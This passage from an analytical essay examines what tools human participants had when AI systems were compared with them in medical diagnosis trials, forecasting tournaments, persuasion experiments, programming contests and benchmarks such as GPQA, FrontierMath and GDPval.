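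The value of search also varied by specialty. In the 159 internal-medicine cases, search raised the share of lists with the right diagnosis from 34.6% to 47.8%, and AMIE raised it slightly more, to 52.8%. In the 42 neurology cases, search raised it from 31.7% to 36.6%, while AMIE raised it to 51.2%. One physician said search worked well when they already had a good idea of the possible diagnoses, and less well otherwise. That may be why search helped general physicians less outside their own field, although 42 cases are too few to be sure.

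Physicians with AMIE scored 51.8%, but they could have scored 59.1% by copying its list. Based on interviews with the physicians, McDuff and colleagues suggest that they stuck to their first list, that their follow-up questions sometimes made AMIE's answers worse, and that AMIE's answers did not clearly show how uncertain they were. The study design may have made physicians more likely to stick to their first list, because each had committed to it just before seeing AMIE's. They still used some of AMIE's advice. With AMIE, they added the right diagnosis in 73 cases and dropped it in 11, compared with 37 and 12 with search.

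AMIE was at a disadvantage because it read only the text, while the physicians also saw the images and tables. But it also had human help, even in the condition labelled "alone". The researchers extracted each patient's history from the article by hand, and the articles were already tidy accounts with enough clues for a specialist to solve the case. The researchers acknowledge that a doctor in a clinic would have to write such an account before the system could use it.

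AMIE was also old by the time the study appeared in *Nature* in April 2025. The researchers had built it on PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, and had already published the same main results in December of that year in *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2023).

Others have since reused the study's unaided baseline to judge newer models. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's o3 model put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 difficult cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 internal-medicine physicians on 302 of them. These physician figures all match McDuff and colleagues' unaided condition. The same physicians scored 24.3% when they could search, which makes o3 about two and a half times as accurate as they were, rather than nearly four times.

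### Microsoft's physicians without search

Microsoft also used cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in a test closer to a real consultation. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 cases into exercises that open with a summary of two or three sentences. The person or AI being assessed then asks questions and orders medical tests, each of which adds to the cost. A language model with the full case file supplies the findings.

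Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, makes one language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who looks for flaws in the leading diagnosis and one who objects to wasteful tests. Running on o3, it correctly diagnosed 79.9% of cases at about $2,400 a case, or 85.5% in a more expensive version. The 21 American and British physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, correctly diagnosed 19.9% at about $2,960 a case. Nori and colleagues described this as four times the accuracy of generalist physicians.

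Nori and colleagues told the physicians not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. The main criticism is that no doctor works this way. Medical Economics describes the comparison as one with physicians "working without colleagues, textbooks or internet access". In their paper, Nori and colleagues call their physician results a first-order approximation and acknowledge that doctors are free to search online, read guidelines, ask colleagues or use a chatbot. They also recruited only generalists, who might have referred such patients to a specialist.

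They give two reasons for the ban. The original cases are online, so a physician could have searched for the answer, and some search engines now add AI-written summaries that might give hints. They also wanted to measure the physicians' own ability rather than indirectly measure the AI tools available to them.

The concern about leaked answers is reasonable, and also applies to McDuff and colleagues' study, where some of the gain from search may have come from finding the published case. It justifies blocking the journal and the open web, but Microsoft could still have provided textbooks and clinical guidelines offline. Without them, the physicians had to work from memory against a model trained on an enormous amount of text.

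McDuff and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much the ban mattered. In their study, search raised the share of correct first diagnoses by about half. The same gain would have raised the score of Microsoft's physicians to about 30%, making MAI-DxO about 2.6 times as accurate as they were instead of four times. The two tasks differ, but the physicians would probably still have scored lower than MAI-DxO if they had been allowed only search. Even the best physician scored 41%, while GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 49.3% without the panel.

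Nori and colleagues ask whether researchers should compare advanced AI with individual physicians or with "entire hospital-like teams of generalists and specialists", and leave the question open. Their system, MAI-DxO, imitates a panel of doctors, so a panel of real doctors with reference works would be a natural comparison. They did not test physicians using MAI-DxO, so their experiment can't show whether a physician would improve on the system's performance.

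A more recent comparison used real hospital records, so it avoids the objection that the cases were puzzles. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, in which an OpenAI model outperformed two experienced physicians who had the same records. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that 67% of the model's diagnoses were right or nearly right, compared with 55% of the physicians'. These two figures do not show how the physicians would have done with the model's help.

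### Does AI alone still come first?

In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 American physicians diagnosed written cases with conventional resources, and half of them also had GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, and says GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above the physicians without it. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports an adjusted difference of two points between the two groups, with an interval from −4 to 8, and notes that the comparison with GPT-4 alone was exploratory.

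The same group later asked 92 physicians to decide how to manage patients. Using GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case. Physicians using it still did not clearly do better than GPT-4 alone, according to *AI Consilium* (2026).

The most direct test with a newer model comes from nephrology, the treatment of kidney disease. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) asked 97 doctors, mostly French nephrologists, to list three possible diagnoses for difficult cases. Doctors without AI included the right diagnosis 37.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for doctors who saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%. The doctors without AI had no other resources, so the 20-point gain might have been smaller if they had been able to search.

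The doctors rarely followed GPT-5's wrong advice, but they often failed to use its correct advice. Of 69 answers that were right at first, they changed only one to a wrong answer after an incorrect suggestion. Of 178 answers that were wrong at first and for which GPT-5 suggested the right answer, they corrected only 85.

The trial also shows why a separate control group matters. Before they saw any suggestion, the doctors in the AI group scored only 25.4%, almost 12 points below the doctors who never had AI. The uplift was therefore 32 points when measured against their own first answers, but 20 points when measured against the control group. The doctors in the AI group may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming, though chance may also have played a part. McDuff and colleagues found a similar gap. Before getting any help, physicians about to use AMIE listed the exact diagnosis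 in 29% of cases, compared with 37% for those about to use search.

Bentegeac and colleagues also summarise a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which tested a system designed for joint work. Clinicians and the AI each assessed a case, and the AI then compared the two assessments. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they gave their opinion before the AI, and 85% when the AI gave its opinion first. The AI alone scored 90%. Better-designed cooperation seems to have brought the clinicians close to the AI's score, but not above it.

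Another trial produced the opposite result. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026), 68 German medical students were given three cases of joint and autoimmune disease. Students with access to both GPT-4o and search named the right diagnosis in 77.5% of answers, compared with 71.6% for GPT-4o alone and 32.4% for students with search but no language model.

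The published percentages show that students with GPT-4o gave six more correct answers out of 102 than GPT-4o alone, and that this lead came from the rheumatoid arthritis case. On the other two cases together, the model was right 67 times out of 68 and the students 61 times. On the arthritis case, 18 of the 34 students were right, while the model was right in only six of its 34 attempts. It usually suggested a juvenile form of arthritis, although the patient was a 20-year-old woman. Consulting the model still did some harm on this case, since 25 students had the right answer beforehand. Two students asked it about the age limit for the juvenile disease and kept their correct diagnosis.

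| Trial and model | People without the AI | People with the AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74%, conventional resources | 76% | 16 points above people without the AI |
| Everett and colleagues, purpose-built system | 75%, conventional resources | 82% or 85% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37.2%, no other resources | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Roemer and colleagues, GPT-4o | 32.4%, search | 77.5% | 71.6% |

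Each trial scored answers differently, so scores are mainly comparable within a row. AI alone scored highest in three of the four trials, though in Everett and colleagues' trial the difference between AI alone and clinicians using AI was not statistically significant. Wu and colleagues' trial with GPT-5.4 points the same way. Newer models have therefore not reversed the usual order in medicine, and the clearest exception used an older model and only three cases.

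How the AI presents its advice also affects the assisted baseline. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, radiology advice in the model's standard format raised physicians' accuracy by 5 points, and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5. Neither gain was statistically distinguishable from zero, although physicians with advice did better overall.

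Evaluators also can't count on doctors to resist wrong advice as well as the nephrologists did. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians on dermatology questions. They answered with help from a model that cited its sources, and were not warned that some answers or citations were wrong. The model improved their accuracy, but it also led them to rely on it when it was wrong.

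### ChatBench: the AI that users get

The deferral argument assumes that a person who uses an AI gets the same answers the AI gives by itself. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tested this in *ChatBench* with 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a benchmark that developers commonly use to compare models. Online workers answered some questions alone and others after chatting with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker model. The workers earned ten cents for each correct answer. The researchers also asked each model every question 50 times.

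The usual benchmark method requires the model to reply with a single letter. Scores from this method differed from those of people using the same model by 21 percentage points on average. Letting the model answer freely, as it does in a chat, cut the difference to 10 points. Even then, the correlation between a model's accuracy on a question and its users' accuracy on that question was only about 0.45. The researchers would have expected at least 0.88 if the two were the same.

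On mathematics, people using GPT-4o scored well above people alone but well below GPT-4o alone. To find out why, Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the user got the question wrong even though GPT-4o alone had got it right in all 50 attempts. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. In the rest it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, usually after the user had asked a related but different question or left out information needed to solve the problem.

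So people can lose an AI's advantage by prompting it poorly, before they have any answer to accept or reject. The nephrologists saw a fixed suggestion, and their losses came from rejecting it, but ChatBench users also lost points through their prompts. Roemer and colleagues removed that source of error by giving students a standard prompt and making them repeat it if they left out part of the case, which may have helped the students score above GPT-4o.

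Some users reached the right answer on questions that a model nearly always got wrong alone. In almost half of those conversations, the model had given the right answer, apparently because the user had phrased the question differently. People using Llama did better than Llama alone on 44% of questions and worse on 39%. With GPT-4o, they did better on 15% and worse on 57%.

For this reason the gap between the two models was much smaller among their users. GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than Llama when each worked alone, but people using GPT-4o scored only 5 to 9 points higher than people using Llama. If the same is true of other models, switching to a better AI raises users' scores much less than the AI's own score. The AI can then increasingly outscore its users, even though they have the newest version.

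However, these workers answered 13 questions in a row, all chosen by somebody else, and had little reason to care about the answers. People who bring their own problems to a chatbot may explain them more carefully. Multiple-choice benchmarks also give the AI alone an unusual advantage, because it receives a complete and precise question.

### How far the results carry

Most participants in these experiments had little practice with the AI. The physicians in McDuff and colleagues' study were using AMIE's interface for the first time, and typically asked it two questions per case. In the nephrology trial, 39% of the doctors had never used a language model. Training may matter a great deal. Bentegeac and colleagues summarise a trial in a lower-middle-income country in which physicians took a course on AI before using it and scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for the control group. That gain was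 much larger than in most other trials, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the course from the effect of the model.

Untrained users may be the right comparison class for an employer, who has to work with the staff as they are, but they are a poor one for judging whether anyone can still add something to the AI. That would require testing the people most skilled at using AI for medicine, like the best freestyle players in chess, and none of these trials screened for them.

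The tasks were short too. Physicians spent about seven minutes revising a diagnosis in the AMIE study and 12 minutes on a case in Microsoft's study. A doctor who looks after a patient for a week can examine her, notice that she is not taking her tablets and change the plan. Written cases remove most of these chances to gain information the AI lacks. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 clinical studies in which language models beat people in only 33% of direct comparisons, and less often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. The review includes many models that have since been replaced, so that percentage is probably out of date.

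The other results are also hard to apply to current AI because the models tested have since been replaced. Better models outperform unaided people on more tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues' first analysis suggests that on such tasks people using AI tend to score below the AI alone. Experiments with old models therefore probably understate how far current AI outscores its users on short, self-contained tasks. Better interfaces could narrow this gap by making good advice easier to recognise.

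Measuring how well people do with a new model requires new participants each time. Chang and colleagues tried to avoid this by training a language model to imitate their users. On questions it had not seen, its simulated conversations predicted the accuracy of GPT-4o's real users better than GPT-4o's own scores did (a correlation of 0.63 versus 0.49). For Llama, the correlation rose only from 0.61 to 0.65, so simulated users can't yet replace real ones.

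## Forecasting, persuasion and programming against people who may use tools

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a prediction that open contests can test. They argue that people's power over the world comes more from technology than from biology, and that AI is another technology people can use. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than "people acting with the help of AI". They concede that in chess, people are so much slower than the machine that they can hardly do better than defer to it, but they think speed matters in few other areas.

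Narayanan and Kapoor expect chance to limit performance in many other tasks, such as forecasting and persuasion, and they think people already perform close to that limit. Even a perfect forecaster would get some elections wrong, because the results depend partly on accidents. They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, especially teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". The essay still contained this wording in August 2026.

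The general claim is about people who have AI, while the prediction is about trained people who may have simple tools. By the deferral argument, AI might never outperform a forecaster who has the same AI. The prediction could more easily turn out false, because a forecaster with a spreadsheet has no AI answer to copy. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that it needs to be more precise, since they do not know how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critic says that events have falsified the predictions about forecasting and persuasion or soon will. Whether the critic is right depends on which people AI has beaten.

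### The Metaculus Cup

Metaculus is a website where people estimate the probability of future events and earn points for accuracy. Metaculus (2026) describes the Metaculus Cup as its most popular tournament for humans, and lets bots enter but not win prizes. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Among hundreds of entrants, other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres and how much Brent crude oil would cost. Entrants earned the most points by staying closest to the right answer for longest.

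Jeffrey Liang estimates that he built the winning bot in under 150 hours, with a couple of thousand dollars for computing and data. It beat four start-ups that had raised a combined total of more than $15 million. The Hindustan Times reports the ranking but not the scores, so the margin of victory is unclear.

Metaculus's general competition rules let human entrants use AI tools as long as the forecasts they submit reflect their own decisions and understanding. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he treats his firm's AI like another professional forecaster who helps him improve his predictions. A forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis.

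The AI therefore beat people who could use AI, but the ranking does not show who used it, which system they used, or how heavily they relied on it. Liang's bot beat an AI-assisted baseline if the best human entrants all had good assistants, but something closer to a tool-assisted baseline if most of them used only a search engine.

The same rules forbid several people to share an account unless a competition permits it, so the Cup mainly pits AI against individuals, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor were most confident about teams. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters either, and they shared a prize of only $5,000.

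The number of entrants also makes the competition look tougher than it is. *AI forecasting in 2026*, an overview of several analyses, reports on a simple bot that Metaculus ran in an earlier Cup, in spring 2026, using Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The bot ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, in the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd against the 54 people who had forecast on most of the questions, which put it in the bottom half. Most entrants answer only a few questions, so ranking above them is weak evidence of forecasting skill. A bot also never misses a forecast update, which under this scoring probably earns it points that busy volunteers lose.

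### Professional forecasters and superforecasters

Metaculus makes a more controlled comparison in FutureEval, a benchmark that sets bots against ten selected "Pro Forecasters". In the tournament that ran from January to April 2026, Metaculus picked the ten bots that had done best on other questions. It then combined their forecasts on 99 questions, usually by taking the median, and did the same with the Pros' forecasts. The bots could not see what the Pros had predicted.

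On a scale where zero means the two sides were equally accurate, the bots scored −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the Pros' narrow win could easily be chance. In the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025, the bots lost clearly, scoring −20.03. The Pros were more accurate on 64% of the 2026 questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

Individually, the Pros did better than the team result suggests. By total score, nine of the ten finished above every bot. One bot, Preseen-Chestnut, had a higher average score than six of the Pros, but it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. Metaculus warns that individual rankings are less reliable than the team comparison, because with so many competitors at least one will rank too high by luck.

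In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass the Pros by mid-2027. It based this projection on ordinary models that all received the same prompt. The best specialised bots outperform those models, so they may pass the Pros sooner.

The published scores do not separate Pros who used AI from Pros who did not. If several Pros used AI, the bots nearly caught up with a rising baseline.

ForecastBench has the opposite problem, because its human forecasts do not change. The Forecasting Research Institute runs this benchmark, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. In July 2026, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the results fit parity better than outperformance. For Cassi AI's system, a statistical test gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data are quite compatible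 with equal accuracy.

Good Judgment, which provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, objected in *Not So Fast* that the benchmark's human forecasts came from a single engagement in 2024. The AI systems answered later questions, so the institute has to compare the two with statistics that get less reliable each month. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the company adds that the benchmark uses only yes-or-no questions and leaves out what superforecasters gain from working in teams. I think both complaints are fair, though Good Judgment has an obvious commercial interest. A superforecaster in 2026 can consult far better AI than one in 2024 could, and the benchmark cannot measure how much that helps. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

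On part of ForecastBench, a very simple tool, the current price on a prediction market, already does about as well as anyone. Entrants receive this price with some questions, and it works as a probability because people in the market bet on outcomes. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared entrants' scores with the price's as of 11 August. Of the entrants with enough resolved questions to test, 442 had scored worse than the price, and none had beaten it after a correction for the number of entrants tested. A Cassi AI system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

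A person with a script that copies the market price would therefore have matched or beaten nearly every AI on those questions. This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that trained people with simple tools would be near the limit of what anyone can know. But the evidence covers only questions that have a market, and a market price reflects the work of many forecasters, some of whom use AI.

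The comparisons also leave out some kinds of questions that decision-makers care about. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the opinion that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, a somewhat stronger claim than the Forecasting Research Institute's own. But the institute's experts consulted for the post thought AI was still worse than the best superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

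### People who forecast with AI help

When researchers give forecasters an AI assistant in a trial, they know who used one. *Programming Prescience* (2026) summarises earlier work by Schoenegger and colleagues, who found that AI-assisted forecasts match those of human forecasters and may beat them. This is evidence that AI can help forecasters, but it doesn't show that a forecaster improves on the AI's own forecasts.

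A pilot study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), examines why some human–AI pairs do better than others. Participants worked with AI and each entered their own probabilities on questions from a real-money prediction market. The researcher chose forecasting because real events determine the scores, whereas in other tests of human–AI work the AI may already have seen the answers, or fluent prose may sway the graders. The researcher concludes that the person's skills and knowledge, or human capital, predict the pair's results, and that the model's benchmark scores do not. Some groups were small, and the researcher presents the findings as hypotheses for a larger trial. If they hold up, the results of an AI-assisted baseline in forecasting depend heavily on who is in it, as they did in freestyle chess.

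### Debaters and canvassers against AI

The strongest evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. It reports four experiments with 6,923 persuadees. In the first three, each persuadee rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group discussed a non-political topic with an AI. The researchers did not tell persuadees whether their partner was human.

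The AI persuaders were leading models of the time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by giving information. The human persuaders ranged from online workers to champion debaters. The table shows how many more points the AI moved opinion than each human group did.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 8.2 |
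| The best tenth in a persuasion tournament of 1,154 online workers | 87 | Four days' notice and three hours of practice conversations | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Seven days' notice | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 21 days' notice, about eight paid hours of research and 1.5 hours of practice | 4.6 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best. They earned a bonus for each conversation based on how they did relative to the AI, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was above the AI's.

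During the conversations, the human persuaders had to write every message themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, which they acknowledge may have slowed people who would normally use prepared answers. They also blocked persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. The paper's main text does not record whether the debaters used AI in their hours of research. The AI therefore beat people who had prepared with whatever sources they liked and then performed without them.

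Next, 43 of the debaters trained for about eight hours against the AI that had beaten them. They could talk to it, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had shifted opinion, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be chance. In the same experiment, they trailed the AI by 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 before training.

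The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. The debaters averaged about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI averaged 294 words and began replying in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). Under these limits, the AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 without them. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

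Hackenburg and colleagues did not test a debater who could send the AI's messages. If their explanation is right, she would make up most of the AI's lead, because she could send as many facts as it does. She could even match the AI by sending every draft unchanged. But checking a 294-word draft at an ordinary reading speed takes more than a minute, and she would lose part of the draft's advantage through that delay.

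In the fourth experiment, people talked with an AI or a professional canvasser and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £820,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

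The effects mostly faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the persuadees who answered again. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. In a new donation decision about four and a half months later, neither the AI's conversations nor the canvassers' made a detectable difference. The persuaders were strangers to the persuadees, so the results may not extend to persuasion by a friend or a family doctor.

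### AtCoder's heuristic contests

Programming contests bear on Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will pull far ahead of people in relatively few tasks, though they made no prediction about such contests. The Japanese site AtCoder runs heuristic contests, in which entrants write programs that find good approximate solutions to an optimisation problem too hard to solve exactly. Entrants with better solutions rank higher.

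The Japanese start-up Sakana AI entered its ALE-Agent in one of these contests, AHC047, on 18 May 2025, with AtCoder's permission. The company's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that the agent came 21st among more than 1,000 human participants. In a later contest, AHC058, it came first, ahead of 804 human participants, using $1,300 of computing. Sakana AI calls this the first known win by an AI agent in a major real-time optimisation contest, and adds that an OpenAI agent had earlier come second in AtCoder's heuristic world tournament.

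Aliyeva (2026), in *AI defeats all programmers at international tournament*, reported the AHC058 win on 9 January and described the 804 people who lost as professional programmers. Sakana AI calls them only human participants, which is a weaker claim.

Those people could use AI too. In rules dated 16 June 2025, AtCoder (2025) let entrants ask chatbots for strategies and have AI write code, including with agents such as Claude Code. It banned automatically generating many solutions and selecting the best, because it feared that the richest entrants would win. AHC047 took place a month earlier, but AtCoder noted that entrants had increasingly used AI in recent years.

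ALE-Agent therefore beat a field in which AI help was allowed, but the contest standings do not show how many people used it. The contest may also have been uneven. Sakana AI attributes the win to "inference-time scaling" with several leading models, which means using more computing power while the models work on a problem. If that included generating and selecting solutions automatically, the agent did something that the rules barred human entrants from doing. In that case, the agent beat programmers who were allowed only a restricted form of AI help, and a programmer free to run the same agent would be harder to beat.

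AtCoder has since changed which tools the humans in this comparison may use. Its *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) bars generative AI, in principle, from short heuristic contests starting with AHC070 on 29 August 2026. Entrants may still use AI to translate the problem statement, and they may use approved tools that complete code as they type. AtCoder explained that AI can now develop ideas, write code and improve it from little more than the problem statement, so it had become hard to ensure that entrants' own reasoning affected their results.

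An AI that wins a short contest after August 2026 will therefore have beaten people who had less AI help than those who lost AHC058, even if the contestants are the same. Anyone who compares AI's ranks across the two periods without checking the rules could mistake weaker human competition for AI progress.

AtCoder plans "Human Only" and "With AI" divisions for its long contests. If both divisions and an AI agent working alone tackled the same problem, the results would give separate scores for people without AI, people with AI, and AI alone, which is not possible now. AtCoder is also considering an official AI service with a fixed allowance for each entrant, which would make the amount of AI help both known and equal.

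A team of people with AI can still win an open programming contest. Akiba, a research scientist at Sakana AI, describes how his Team Unagi won the 2025 ICFP Programming Contest after giving its hand-written code to ShinkaEvolve, the company's system for improving programs. His account is a good example of people and AI dividing the work, but he works for the tool's maker, and the account doesn't show how ShinkaEvolve would have done without the team's code.

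### Narayanan and Kapoor's best replies

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay already contains their strongest reply on persuasion. They predicted that AI would not outperform trained people at getting someone to act against their own self-interest. They also criticised an earlier test in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity. Because people often donate willingly, they argued, such a test does not necessarily show whether AI could persuade people to do something dangerous. That objection applies even more to donating a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and people who change their minds about a policy in a survey give up nothing.

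This reply saves the prediction as they worded it, but not their reason for making it, which was that trained people were already near the limit of what persuasion can achieve. Elite debaters moved opinion by about eight points, and the AI moved it by about 13. The debaters were therefore not near the limit, unless a person's limit is for some reason much lower for opinions than for costly actions.

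Their claim about forecasting holds up better. They said that AI would not *meaningfully outperform* trained people, and both the Pros' result and ForecastBench are compatible with a tie. If people are near the limit of forecasting accuracy, we should also expect a tie after AI catches up. But the bots gained almost 19 points on the Pros in less than a year, and if the bots go on to win clearly, the Pros cannot have been near the limit. The next few FutureEval tournaments should settle much of the question.

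Narayanan and Kapoor may also have underestimated how often speed matters. The forecaster who wrote in Telling the Future calls AI's speed and capacity its main advantage, because it can do research in half an hour that would take the forecaster a week. Speed also appears to explain the AI's lead over the debaters, and it helps in a four-hour contest too.

They could answer that people gain the same speed by using AI, which returns to their general claim about people acting with its help. None of the open contests can refute that claim, because nobody recorded how much help the people had. In controlled experiments, a person working with an AI scored lower on average than the better of the two alone, which is some evidence against the claim. But the claim is nearly impossible to disprove, because a person can always tie with the AI by copying it.

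Narayanan and Kapoor use the claim to argue that AI will be much easier to control if it is not meaningfully more capable than people assisted by it. Someone who ties with an AI only by accepting everything it proposes is not controlling it, so their argument also requires that the assisted person can tell when the AI is wrong.

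## What tools the humans had in AI benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. Its developers choose the people who provide the human scores, so they can set rules on tools and write them down, which would have settled many of the doubts about the open contests. But some of the best-known benchmarks have very different rules. When an AI's score passes the "human baseline", readers can't tell from that label alone whether the people had a search engine, an AI assistant or neither.

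### Web access in GPQA and FrontierMath

GPQA, from 2023, has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, with four options each. Domain experts wrote them to be "Google-proof", so that a clever outsider could not simply look up the answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from other fields scored 34%, despite having unrestricted web access and spending over 30 minutes on average. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting questions they later recognised as flawed.

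Random guessing scores 25%, so the gap in knowledge is larger than the gap in scores. If people either know an answer or guess at random, the outsiders knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%. A model that scored 50% would have beaten the tool-assisted outsiders but not the experts.

Many developers now use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that has no useful human score. It includes only questions that both expert checkers got right and most of the outsiders got wrong, so the checkers necessarily scored 100% and the outsiders were bound to do badly. The 65% score is for the full set, so a chart that shows it beside Diamond results compares people and AI on different questions.

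In 2023 it hardly mattered whether the outsiders could consult a chatbot, since GPT-4 scored only 39% on Diamond. Later models do much better, so anyone who repeated the test today would have to ban chatbots, or the scores would measure the chatbots' ability instead of the outsiders'.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, held a competition at MIT in 2025 to find a human baseline on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that range from undergraduate level to ones that challenge Fields medallists. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes the competition. About forty outstanding undergraduates and subject experts formed eight teams, and each team had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside their team.

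The teams solved between 13% and 26% of the problems, with an average of 19%. OpenAI's o4-mini beat the average team by solving five of the 23, or 22%. But together the teams solved about 35% of the problems, including every one that o4-mini solved. Epoch AI considers the 19% a little low for humans, because no team had experts in all four advanced subjects. It considers the 35% too high, because people got eight attempts at each problem and the model got only one.

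Epoch AI also tried to estimate how the teams would do on the whole benchmark, where the hardest problems make up a smaller share. This raised the average team's score to about 30% and the eight teams' combined score to 52%. The same adjustment gave o4-mini about 37%, but its measured score on the whole benchmark was 19%, so the adjusted human scores are probably too high as well.

Time may have limited the teams more than the ban on AI did. They had under 12 minutes per problem, or 47 to 59 minutes of one member's time if they divided the work. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI announced on the same page in June 2026 that it had dealt with errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. If the 23 competition problems were typical, about ten of them had some error, so the human scores don't quite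 apply to the current benchmark.

### The "unaided" experts in GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers office work in 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned examples of their own work into tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. Other experts in the occupation then compared the professional's work with an AI's, without labels showing which was which. They rated the work of the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's on 47.6% of tasks.

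In their GDPval speed comparison, Patwardhan and colleagues call the professionals "unaided". They must mean without help from the models under test, because professionals use software to make technical drawings and slide decks. Their detailed descriptions of how they recruited the professionals and checked the tasks include no rule on software or AI assistants. Some of the professionals may have used a chatbot, as many office workers did by 2025. GDPval's human baseline therefore probably reflects work done with software and an unknown amount of AI help.

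The researchers also left out tasks that need proprietary software, extensive unwritten knowledge or communication with other people. Professionals would probably have their largest advantage over an AI on those tasks.

They used a calculation to estimate what a professional could achieve with AI. In their simplest scenario, she asks the model for the finished work, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the work is not good enough. Let *H* be the time she needs to do the task by hand, *M* the time the model takes, *R* the time she takes to review its work, and *w* the share of tasks on which that work is good enough. The expected time per task is *M + R + (1 − w)H*.

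On average *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109. GPT-5 took between four and five minutes, and its *w* was 39%. With GPT-5, the professional's expected time is about 360 minutes, so she works 1.12 times as fast as she would by hand. GPT-5 alone was 90 times as fast, ignoring quality and review. With GPT-4o, whose *w* was only 12.5%, the professional would have been slower than without it. Reviewing a model's output saves time overall only when *w* is above about 28%.

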